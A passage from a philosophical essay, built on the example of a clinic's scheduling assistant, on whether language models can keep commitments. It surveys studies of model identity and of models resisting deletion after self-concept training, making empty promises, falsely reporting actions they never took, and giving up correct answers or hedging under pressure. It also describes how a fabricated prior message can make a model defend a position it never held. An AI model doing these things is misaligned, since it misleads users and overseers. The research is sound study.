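Vulnerability isn't enough either, as their example of an airline desk agent shows. Automated systems choose new flights and trace lost bags, so the agent can do little except direct stranded passengers to an app. Their anger can hurt her, but she has no power to put it to good use. The clinic's manager would be in the same position if the software didn't allow changes to bookings. Because the manager can open the file and move the appointment, the daughter's complaint can make a difference.

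### Assigning something to lose

Institutions might be able to give an AI system something to lose. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer when doing so is useful, rather than as a fact about what an AI system really is. They think a society could give an AI system some parts of the bundle without the rest, just as someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. One possible arrangement is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which an AI system could be penalized but couldn't vote.

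Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to defend it and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay what is owed. This procedure doesn't depend on the ship minding what happens to it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

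This directly challenges the loss condition, because it describes a sanction on something without interests. But selling a ship compensates the victim, and the threat of sale puts pressure on the owner, who does have interests. When an agent has no owner, only the compensation remains, which is liability without answerability. For example, a court could pay the daughter from an account in the assistant's name without finding out why her father missed his appointment.

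Conferring a status on a model may do more than conferring one on a ship, because a model can at least produce a defence or a retraction. Suppose the clinic had a rule that it would reopen a booking whenever the assistant withdrew a reason for it, and let both patients put their case again. The withdrawal would then have consequences for the clinic and its patients, even if the assistant lost nothing by it. This would weaken Fenoglio's objection that a model has no position within the practice. The daughter would still need to know whether the assistant withdrew reasons when it should, and an institution can't settle that by making a rule.

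Assigned personhood also carries a risk for the daughter. If the assistant were the responsible party and had only a small fund, the clinic might use this arrangement to limit what it had to pay. *Tool or Colleague?* argues against personhood for AI and describes the alarm after the European Parliament recommended considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Robots with that status would have to make good any damage they caused. The case for such a status is strongest when nobody can find an owner, so it is weaker here, where the daughter knows which clinic she wrote to.

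Leibo and colleagues also require anything with obligations to have an "address", a stable identity that lets others find it and hold it to those obligations. They therefore limit their proposal to agents that persist and remember past interactions, and exclude the underlying models. The clinic's assistant may keep nothing from one conversation to the next. A court that wanted to arrest it would have to decide whether to seize the weights, the clinic's product or the record of the daughter's conversation.

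## What in a language model could last long enough to keep a commitment

The daughter has much the same difficulty as that court. She can get "stable" withdrawn only if whatever made the claim still exists when she presents it with Tuesday's entry. Several things contributed to the assistant's reply, and they last for very different lengths of time.

| Candidate | What persists | What ends it | Who could reach it with a challenge |
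|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same numerical values in every conversation | Deleting every copy, or arguably retraining | The developer, by training on the complaint |
| A running instance | A process and the text it is working on | The process stopping | The daughter, if she writes in time |
| The thread | The conversation's accumulated text, on whichever machines | Nobody loading the text again | The daughter, while the clinic's software loads it |
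| The character | A recognisable set of traits across many threads | Retraining, or a prompt that brings out a different character | Anyone, but only in their own thread |
| The product | The clinic's service, with its files, instructions and saved notes | The clinic withdrawing it | Patients, families and staff |

The weights last well, but they are a poor candidate because they produce different claims for different families. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that because a basic model is stateless, we can observe patterns across many calls but not the history of one individual. It concludes that this is a barrier to treating the model as a stable subject of responsibility. This seems right about the weights but is less convincing about the thread, which includes everything written so far.

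### Talking to a thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that people talk to the thread, a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs. Something has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs. So his view doesn't require language models to have minds.

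*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates that Chalmers rules out. The model itself won't do, because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. A particular machine won't do either, because data centres often pass a conversation between machines, and each machine handles many conversations at once. Another candidate is what philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last.

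Something can be real even if it is spread over many machines. Chalmers gives the example of an online shopping basket, which may run on computers around the world but still holds your shopping when you pay.

The thread suits the daughter's purpose, since it contains both the word "stable" and her challenge to it. However, Chalmers's definition makes threads very easy to continue. One instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier one's conversation as its own context. The daughter could save the conversation and load it into a rival company's model as its history. By the definition, that model would continue the thread. It might write, "I was wrong to call him stable," but nobody would think this withdrew the claim made by the clinic's assistant.

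But if the clinic switched to the rival model and loaded the same text, the same sentence probably would count as a retraction. The computation could be identical in both cases, so the difference must come from who is running the model and in what role, which the definition leaves out.

She could also load the conversation twice, and one copy might defend "stable" while the other withdrew it. Both would be successors of the original, and the definition gives her no way to choose between them. If a receptionist made two contradictory statements, she could ask which one the receptionist stood by.

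Congdon thinks threads may not last even within one conversation. Software could switch between two companies' models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent, though he hasn't tested this. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each produced by the preceding text and whichever model's weights were used next. If he is right, whatever wrote "stable" no longer existed by the end of the sentence. But a receptionist has also finished speaking by the time anyone challenges what they said, so the commitment depends on whether something later is bound by what was said.

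### Birch's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no single partner is present throughout a conversation with a language model. In a 2025 manifesto on AI consciousness, he calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". A data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the step after that. Birch says that only a written record connects these steps.

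He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. If your doctor promised to pass full transcripts to the next one, you wouldn't conclude that you had the same doctor each time.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than a transcript connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that components called attention heads can use later. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 100 earlier positions through 8 heads in each of 80 layers. That makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

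Some of these links seem to carry plans. When researchers had Claude write a line to rhyme with one about grabbing a carrot, they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model began the line, which ended with that word. Beckmann and Butlin think this activity did much of what an intention does, since it came before the action, guided it and helped cause it.

When a conversation moves to another machine, the software usually rebuilds the stored numbers by running the transcript through the model again. If the model is the same, the rebuilt numbers are almost identical. So if the daughter replies after lunch, the assistant can recover nearly the same internal states it had when it wrote "stable". This requires the software to send the same text. If it leaves out the reasoning trace, the new states will lack whatever the trace contributed.

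A different model can't use the numbers the old model computed and has to compute its own. If the switch happens partway through the rhyme, the new model might work toward a different final word. Beckmann and Butlin infer that changing the model probably creates a new mind, even though the conversation continues, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

Their reply weakens Birch's claim that only the transcript connects the steps. But his comparison with doctors also shows that the daughter may not need a lasting individual, because correcting a claim requires less persistence than taking the blame for it. A new doctor who reads in the notes that a colleague called the father stable can check the file, see Tuesday's entry and withdraw the diagnosis. The daughter would then have the correction she wanted, even though the new doctor can't be blamed for the colleague's carelessness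 and, if asked "Why did you say he was stable?", can fairly answer that she didn't.

The new doctor can do this partly because she works for the same practice that employed the previous doctor. Without that connection, she would only be giving a second opinion.

### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply differently to Birch. They think the character emerges between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other, whereas Birch looks for it inside the machinery. On this view, the character could survive a change of machine, and even a change of model.

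Keeling and Street's argument uses Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. On this view, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it gives us a better way to predict its behaviour than describing its parts does. They ask what follows if Dennett is right, without trying to prove that he is.

One argument starts with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. You could predict the game at least as well from what the players want as from what the queen wants, and the players' wants would also cover the moments when they stop to argue about the rules. So we don't need to count the queen as an extra mind.

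Keeling and Street see no player behind a chatbot's character. They cite early evidence that tuned models, outside the usual conversational format, often produce text that makes no sense as the behaviour of any person. The character is also more than the user's invention, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. People who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can send the request and see, whereas two castaways who disagreed about what Wilson would do next would have no way to check.

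But a pattern can be real without including a tendency to keep commitments. If the clinic's assistant dropped every claim as soon as anyone objected, we could predict its behavior very well by attributing to it a strong desire to please. It would then have beliefs and desires by Dennett's standard, but arguing with it would be useless.

Keeling and Street also compare characters to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn, to show that dispositions can survive a change in whoever has them. Promises are harder to pass on. If one Roberts promised to spare a certain ship, the next would have to know about the promise, which he couldn't learn from Roberts's reputation for ruthlessness, and accept that it came with the job.

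Conversations at the clinic have the same problem. Researchers have found that the Assistant character corresponds to a recognisable region in a model's internal activity. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one team had models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and measured the activity each role produced. In one model, 4 dimensions out of more than 4,000 accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three models tested, the main dimension separated the usual Assistant from more exotic characters. This is good evidence that the same character appears in many threads. But the Assistant in the next family's thread has no access to what the daughter was told in hers. Sharing a character doesn't bind it to what was said there, just as two receptionists who trained together and have the same manner aren't bound by what the other tells a patient.

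Keeling and Street accept that a character can change gradually, as people do, and remain the same character. A prompt that suddenly overrides the model's usual behaviour may instead replace the character with a new one. If commitments belonged to the character, whoever wrote such a prompt could cancel them. The clinic could escape the commitment made by saying "stable" by changing its instructions overnight, which can't be right.

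### What a model takes "I" to mean

The assistant might have its own view of what it is. Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *The Artificial Self* (2026), explore the conceptions models could have of their own identities and how these might affect safety. Hao and Ho, in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), tested what happens when training gives a model one of these conceptions.

The researchers wrote definitions of five possible selves: the weights, the running process with its current text, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, and its preferences. For each definition, they made 1,200 short dialogues in which a model answers questions about what it is, and removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value. They then took five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and trained a separate version of each model on each set of dialogues.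 They offered the resulting 25 versions a series of choices.

The models became more protective of whatever they were trained to identify with. Those trained to identify with their weights rejected a plan to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Those trained to identify with the running process rejected a plan to end it 52 points more often. Many of the trained models became more willing to accept changes to the other attributes, so the training didn't make them more protective of everything.

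Hao and Ho also described an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was the model itself.

| Trained to identify with | Said the copy was itself | Approved handing its work to the copy and shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | Under 1% | 47% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% |

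These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They didn't test whether a model would keep a promise made by its copy. One would naturally expect a model that identifies with its running process to disown the copy's promises, and one that identifies with its weights to accept them.

Even if that turned out to be true, the daughter shouldn't let the assistant's self-conception decide what it is bound by. A man who became convinced that he was a new person every morning would still owe yesterday's debts. And if a few thousand sentences can change what a model calls "I", a developer could train an assistant to deny responsibility for every earlier conversation, or to accept responsibility for the whole thread, which isn't one of the five selves Hao and Ho defined. Either kind of training would affect how well the assistant keeps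 track of its commitments, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant has any.

### A notebook, a change of staff and an update

Milco's forgetful person couldn't keep up with the exchange of reasons because she kept forgetting new commitments. That person could be a receptionist who has severe amnesia and keeps a notebook. By the afternoon, she has forgotten telling the daughter that her father was stable. When the daughter calls, the receptionist finds the entry in her own handwriting, checks the file and withdraws the claim. She seems to have made a commitment and dealt with it properly. So a commitment can survive without memory, as long as there is a record and the person treats it as hers.

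Neither of these is enough alone. The daughter can also read a record of the conversation on her phone, but that doesn't commit her to defending "stable". And if a colleague forged an entry in the notebook, the receptionist might sincerely apologise for something she had never said. She could at least compare the handwriting, but a language model is more exposed to such forgery because the customer's software can write its earlier messages for it.

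Treating a record as one's own also requires using its parts together, not just reciting them when asked. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares this to the difference between playing a chord and playing its notes one after another. An agent might correctly state its name, role, constraints and goals on separate occasions without ever having all of them active at once. In the clinic, the assistant might recall that it called the father stable, and at another time that it should correct its mistakes, but never connect the two while filling this afternoon's appointments. The father would still be waiting, even though the assistant would pass a memory test.

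The clinic might persist in another way. If all the staff were replaced over a few years, nobody there would remember the daughter, but the clinic would still owe her whatever it owed her before. A new manager takes over the files and the obligations along with the job. This is hard to explain if commitments require the kind of psychological continuity that Birch finds missing in chatbots. Organisations can keep commitments through records, roles and people who accept both. Whether the assistant's words count as the clinic's is a separate question, but the clinic lasts long enough to be bound by them.

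Suppose the daughter comes back a week later. The developer has since updated the model, and the clinic's software loads the transcript of her first conversation. Is she talking to the same thing that told her that her father was stable?

| View | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, because the new model continues the thread |
| Beckmann and Butlin | Probably not, because a new model brings a new mind |
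| Keeling and Street | Yes, if the new model can carry on the same character |
| Birch | No, and nothing lasted through the first conversation either |

She can often manage without knowing who is right. If the assistant reads "stable" alongside Tuesday's entry, withdraws it and reopens the booking, it has done what the amnesiac receptionist did, or at least what the new doctor did. The disagreement matters more if she wants to blame the assistant. If the old model tended to skip recent entries and the update fixed this, Chalmers's view allows her to say that the assistant was careless last week and has improved, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's view she would be criticising a new assistant for its predecessor's mistake.

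The persistence that step 2 requires depends on what the commitment is for. Defending or withdrawing a reason requires something that people can reach for as long as they may fairly challenge the reason. It needs a reliable record and a role that makes it responsible for that record. The period for challenges could be a few minutes for a remark about opening hours and several weeks for a decision about someone's treatment. Blame also requires that the thing blamed be the thing that was at fault.

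### Promises the assistant can't keep

Keeping a promise can require more than answering for a reason. An assistant that has called the father stable can wait until someone challenges that claim, but if it promises to tell the daughter when an earlier slot comes up, it has to act without hearing from her again.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, borrow a definition from research on software agents that makes this precise. A commitment has six parts,

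c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩,

where x owes y the action α once condition φ holds, within the period δ, unless ρ releases x. In the clinic's case, x is the assistant, y is the daughter, φ is a cancellation, α is sending her a message, δ is the rest of the week, and ρ might be her saying that she no longer needs the slot. The assistant must be able to act at whatever point in the week a cancellation comes. If it runs only when someone writes in, and has no tool for scheduling or watching the calendar, it can't. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. It differs from a broken promise because the assistant's set-up already makes it impossible to keep at the moment of promising.

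An assistant might also promise to remember something when it has no memory between conversations, or say that a colleague will call when it has no way of asking one to. An assistant with the right tool still has to use it. If it writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" but never sets the reminder, it has done nothing to keep a promise it could have kept.

Tang and colleagues tested whether AI assistants make promises they can't keep, using 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Some versions of the assistant had no tools. Others had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and some of these also had either a scheduler, a memory that lasted between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. When four fairly small open-weight models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their replies contained a promise the model couldn't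 keep or a report of an action it hadn't taken. The rate was lower, at 4.4 per cent, for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead of promising. But even with the right tool, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made the promise without using it.

These figures don't show how often chatbots make empty promises in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues found almost no suitable requests in public chat logs and used templates to write more than half of the requests in their set. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, though human labels agreed with the method reasonably well.

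When the request was impossible, the small models failed nearly half as often if the prompt stated that they ran only when the user wrote and remembered nothing afterwards. The equivalent information made no difference when a scheduler was available. Stricter instructions to use the tool or say no prevented most failures but made the models refuse more requests they could have handled. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones worked better, with fewer needless refusals.

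A scheduler or a memory therefore gives an assistant a way to keep a commitment but doesn't ensure that the assistant will use it. This still matters for step 3, which says that a language model lacks at least one of the features that commitment requires. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues could connect a few tools to even a small model and so enable it to act the next day or recall an earlier conversation. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) likewise describes agents that can outlive a chat, a model version or the machine they run on. A supporter of step 3 who relies on persistence would have to say that these tools belong to the deployment and not to the language model. The tools are indeed not part of the weights, but the receptionist's notebook isn't part of her brain either, and it would be odd to deny for that reason that she can keep her word.

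The receptionist controls her notebook, but the clinic decides what the assistant's memory keeps. *Identity Is More Than Recall* treats who may change an agent's lasting properties as part of what identity means for such agents, and it uses a written contract to record versions and authorised updates. The clinic might have no such rules. If it set the memory to clear after thirty days and someone challenged the assistant on day 31, the assistant would have no record of having called anyone stable. The daughter would still have the messages on her phone, and she could reasonably hold the clinic to them, since it shouldn't be able to end a commitment by deleting its own copy.

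## How models respond when their reasons are challenged

Suppose the clinic has kept its records, and the assistant can see both the word "stable" and the daughter's message about Tuesday. It could hold its position for a reason, such as a nurse having marked the entry as another patient's. It could retract the claim because the entry shows that her father has got worse. It could capitulate because she is angry or persistent. Or it could keep qualifying the claim, writing that he may be broadly stable in some respects, until she has nothing definite left to challenge.

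A single conversation often can't show which of these has happened. If the daughter writes that the file shows a decline and that she is furious, and the assistant moves the booking, either the decline or the fury could be responsible. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by writing four versions of each scenario. One adds a relevant fact, one adds somebody pressing for the conclusion that the fact supports, one adds both, and one adds neither. Suppose they asked the clinic's assistant how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the father needed an appointment today, and got these answers:

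| | Daughter doesn't insist | Daughter insists |
|---|---|---|
| Without Tuesday's entry | 30 | 50 |
| With Tuesday's entry | 70 | 80 |

On average, the entry raises the answer by ½[(70 − 30) + (80 − 50)] = 35 points and her insistence raises it by ½[(50 − 30) + (80 − 70)] = 15 points, so this assistant would be responding to the reason but also to the pressure.

When Guo and Cui ran tests of this kind on small open-weight models, how the models compared often depended on the wording of the controls or the form of the answer. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move away from what the person wanted. An assistant that became less willing to see the father because his daughter insisted wouldn't be responding to her reasons either.

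It also matters what replaces the old answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and then objected to their answers, for example by claiming to be an expert. Both models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one slightly more than 40 per cent of the time. One model also withdrew a correct answer without offering a new one in 8.2 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 1.4 per cent. The same objections led the models to correct only about 13 per cent of their wrong answers. Withdrawing an answer was a mistake here because the answer was right, but the daughter could be owed a reply like "I withdraw that, he may not be stable".

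### Defending a moral verdict

Unlike a trivia question, a moral dilemma such as which patient should go first may have more than one reasonable answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, therefore scored how well models defended whatever verdict they reached. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas, all from the most ambiguous part of an existing collection.

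Each model first gave a verdict and a justification. Another model, the judge, identified the type of argument used, mostly from a list of thirteen that Walton and others had described. Each type comes with critical questions, which the judge adapted to the dilemma. For instance, if the clinic's assistant had relied on a doctor's opinion to call the father stable, the judge might have asked whether the doctor had examined him since Tuesday. The model answered the questions, and two judges marked whether its claims were reasonable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. A defence failed if a single answer, or the defence as a whole, got the lowest mark on any of these three criteria.

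Henselmans and colleagues did all this twice for each verdict, once for the justification and once for the reasoning that came before it. With two judges, that would have made 7,200 scored cells. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, which removed 400, and refusals and technical errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778.

| Model | Cells with a failure | Commitment stability (0 to 1) | Same type of argument in reasoning and justification |
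|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Overall, 18.2 per cent of cells contained a failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of these. The models' claims were nearly always relevant and usually reasonable. Defences failed mostly because the claims didn't support the conclusion strongly enough.

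Commitment stability measures whether a model kept to one position while answering the questions. It didn't count towards failure, because changing one's mind can be the right response to a good question. Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright in only 2.1 per cent of cells. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least stable model, got the lowest mark in only 9.3 per cent of its cells, though it got the middle mark, for hedging or weakening its position, in 75 per cent.

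The models usually qualified their claims and seldom retracted them. Defences with weak support contained about 13 words like "might" and "perhaps" per thousand, compared with about 9 in the others, although the two groups were similar in length. Almost 97 per cent of all defences contained no phrase of open concession, such as "you're right". This resembles the evasive arguing that Walton and Krabbe thought made discussion pointless. If the assistant weakens its claim to "he may have been stable in certain respects", the daughter can't tell whether it still claims that her father can wait.

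But qualifying a claim can also be honest. If Tuesday's entry is hard to interpret, "probably stable" is a better description than "stable", and these dilemmas were chosen for their ambiguity. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate a justified qualification from an evasive one, and that nobody affected by the verdict took part. The daughter could reply that "probably" isn't good enough when her father's health is at stake, or accept it and agree to wait until tomorrow.

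The last column of the table shows that, in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning was available used one type of argument in its reasoning and another in its justification. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. For example, the clinic's assistant might decide on grounds of fairness, then tell the daughter that waiting will do her father no harm. Both arguments could be good, but if she refuted the second, she wouldn't have answered the one that led to the decision. Some of the apparent changes may be classification errors, since a single judge labelled every text.

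That judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote the critical questions, helped to mark the defences and was one of the nine models tested. The other judge, GPT-5.4, was also tested and did best. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, and people decided the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly, but probably not because it judged itself harshly, since GPT-5.4 found its defences insufficient about as often. Llama 3.3's result is less reliable because it often didn't follow the required format, so the judges marked text that the software had divided in the wrong place.

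### Replaying a conversation without the challenge

A model may change its answer when someone challenges it, but it may also do so when someone merely asks again. On some long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed about a quarter of its answers without being challenged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) allows for this with a method called SycoLens. The method replays a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request for a final answer, then replays the same conversation without the user's line. If the model changes its answer in 40 per cent of replays with the line and 26 per cent without it, the line raises the rate of changed answers by only 14 percentage points.

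The study included about 760,000 replays on eleven models. In the main test, the models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly or acceptably. Some user lines stated the opposite verdict to the model's, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." Others disputed the answer without naming a verdict, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows how many percentage points each of these two lines added to the rate of changed verdicts in four of the models.

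| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, different stated opinions produced similar rankings of which models were easiest to move, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Polite disputes also produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.88. But the correlation between the rankings from an opinion and those from a dispute averaged −0.01.

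This is surprising, because only two verdicts were available. A user who says that "acceptable" isn't right has implied "wrong", so both lines reveal which verdict the user prefers. They may still test different tendencies. An opinion gives the model a verdict to adopt, while a dispute casts doubt on the model's answer and leaves it to produce the alternative. A model could easily tend to agree with users' opinions without tending to change its answer when they question it, or the reverse.

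That explanation is plausible but unproven, since the lines also differ in other ways, such as how confident the user sounds. The rankings became more alike when the models could answer only yes or no, with a correlation between 0.34 and 0.65 depending on how Huang and Zhang corrected for a drift towards "no". Whatever the explanation, a clinic shouldn't assume that an assistant which keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" will also keep it when told "I think he's getting worse."

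The user's stated opinion had the most effect where the model was already undecided. Huang and Zhang had put each story to each model 21 times beforehand. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were most evenly split, the opinion raised its rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 percentage points. It can be reasonable for someone who is torn to give weight to another person's view. But the opinion also raised the rate by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 of the model's answers had agreed, even though the user had given no reason for it.

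Claude Opus 5 did not measurably change its verdicts on the moral stories, even those where its own answers were evenly divided. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study late, changed its original verdict twice in 24,000 replays. The user's lines contained no argument, so keeping the verdict was defensible, but a model that ignored every objection, good or bad, would get the same result.

### Whether a stated reason does any work

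Huang and Zhang also tested whether a model is harder to talk out of a verdict when it has given a reason for it. They replaced the model's earlier answer with either a bare verdict or the same verdict and a rationale the model had written. They then added a line in which the user confidently stated the opposite. If the rationale works as a reason, a model that has it in context should have less cause to give way to a user who offers no reason.

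Across nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of the user's line by an average of only 3.1 percentage points. The user's line had little effect on four of these models even when the verdict came without a rationale, so a rationale could reduce it only slightly. Among the other five, the reduction was 6.3 points. These small reductions don't by themselves show that the reasons didn't matter. A model that can work out again why an action was wrong doesn't need to see its earlier explanation, just as a competent receptionist can defend a triage decision without rereading her notes.

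The filler result is harder to explain that way. Huang and Zhang wrote passages about as long as the rationales that claimed careful thought but contained no argument, and these gave much of the protection that the rationales did. The content of the argument clearly added something only for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a receptionist defended her description of a patient as "stable" just as firmly after writing "I have considered this carefully" as after writing "his blood pressure has been steady all week", his blood pressure would not be the reason she stood by it.

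It was easier to tell whether models reconsidered on the arithmetic problems, because each problem had a correct answer and the replies showed whether a model had redone the calculation. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 15 per cent of its replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, that rose to between 70 and 91 per cent, so the user's challenge seems to have worked as a request to check the answer. Most of the replies with new working ended with the correct answer.

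Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, switched its answer 98 per cent of the time when a user confidently stated the opposite answer and the model showed no new working. In one replay it said it would recalculate more carefully, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value that supported the user's answer. The daughter might easily mistake such a reply for a proper reconsideration.

In a further test, Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a full calculation, presented as its own, in which one faulty step led to a wrong answer. When a user disputed the answer, the model corrected it in 57 per cent of replies to one wording of the challenge and 38 per cent of replies to another. When the calculation was sound, the model abandoned it in only 6 and 4 per cent of replies, respectively. In a sample of replies to the faulty calculation, 39 per cent identified the faulty step or the correct value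 at that step, and all of those replies corrected the answer.

Of these results, this one comes closest to what the daughter wants, a reply in which the model finds what was wrong with the reason and withdraws the conclusion because of it. But the model still corrected a wrong answer less often when it came with a faulty calculation than when it came with no working, by 29 points under one wording and 41 under the other.

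### Bad arguments and borrowed ones

The users in these replays objected without giving reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instead gave models an argument with as little social pressure as possible. They first had a model write a case for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the case for the wrong answer and asked again.

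Seven models tested across 57 subjects abandoned correct answers at rates ranging from 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. They did so most often on questions about moral disputes, at 80.8 per cent on average, and least often on elementary mathematics, at 20.9 per cent. Overall, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than single sentences.

The models had received a reason, though a bad one, so this isn't quite capitulation. People also fall for bad arguments, and a receptionist who did would still have to answer for the booking. But a model that gives up 97 per cent of its correct answers can hardly be assessing the arguments. The low rates are ambiguous too, since Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and leaving them on might have helped the models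 spot the flaws.

Every model gave way more often when the prompt described the argument as the model's own work from an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 points, and the largest was 18.7. The argument was worded the same in both conditions, so the description alone caused the increase.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a stronger effect of this kind in moral dilemmas. They asked eight models to place themselves on a seven-point scale between two options, then falsely told them that they had previously chosen a different number. GPT-4o came to favour the attributed answer in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 29 per cent when the prompt said only that some people found that position reasonable. Newer models came to favour the attributed answer in between 12 and 42 per cent of trials.

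Wang and Koch then argued for the position that each model had originally held. Seven of the eight models each kept between 26 and 47 per cent of the false positions, defending claims they had never made. This is a serious weakness when the customer's software can write the assistant's earlier messages, because anyone who controls those messages can insert a position that the model may then defend. It also shows that a model can keep to a recorded position without having reached it by weighing reasons.

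The same researchers found that models accepted moral views more readily when those views were close to their own. They also found that several stronger models kept their position when two others disagreed and one agreed, but gave way when all three disagreed. People show similar patterns. How close a view is to one's own and how many others hold it are not much of a reason to accept a moral conclusion, though agreement among independent, well-informed people may count for something.

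Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, found a sharper contrast between factual and moral questions. They told nine mostly older models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. On factual questions, this led GPT-4o to correct a wrong answer 20.9 per cent of the time and to abandon a right answer for a wrong one 6.4 per cent of the time. The ratio of these rates, about 3.3, suggests that the model could partly tell good advice from bad. Averaged over the nine models, the ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones, so on moral questions the models followed good and bad advice about equally often.

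However, before anyone pushed them, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral verdicts only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If they couldn't identify the approved verdict, they had little chance of telling which advice led towards it. The result may reflect that set of questions more than how models treat moral reasons.

### Correcting a mistake that nobody has challenged

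The daughter happened to know about Tuesday, but another family might have to depend on the assistant to notice its own error. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard (2026) asks whether a speaker who said something false in good faith must take it back on discovering the mistake. According to the philosopher John MacFarlane, a speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it isn't true as assessed from the speaker's current context. Some professions impose a similar duty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must correct any false statement of material fact they have made to a court.

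Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether three small models would correct themselves without being prompted to. They collected wrong answers that each model contradicted when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after each wrong answer. The share of these answers that a model took back ranged from 1.5 per cent to about a quarter.

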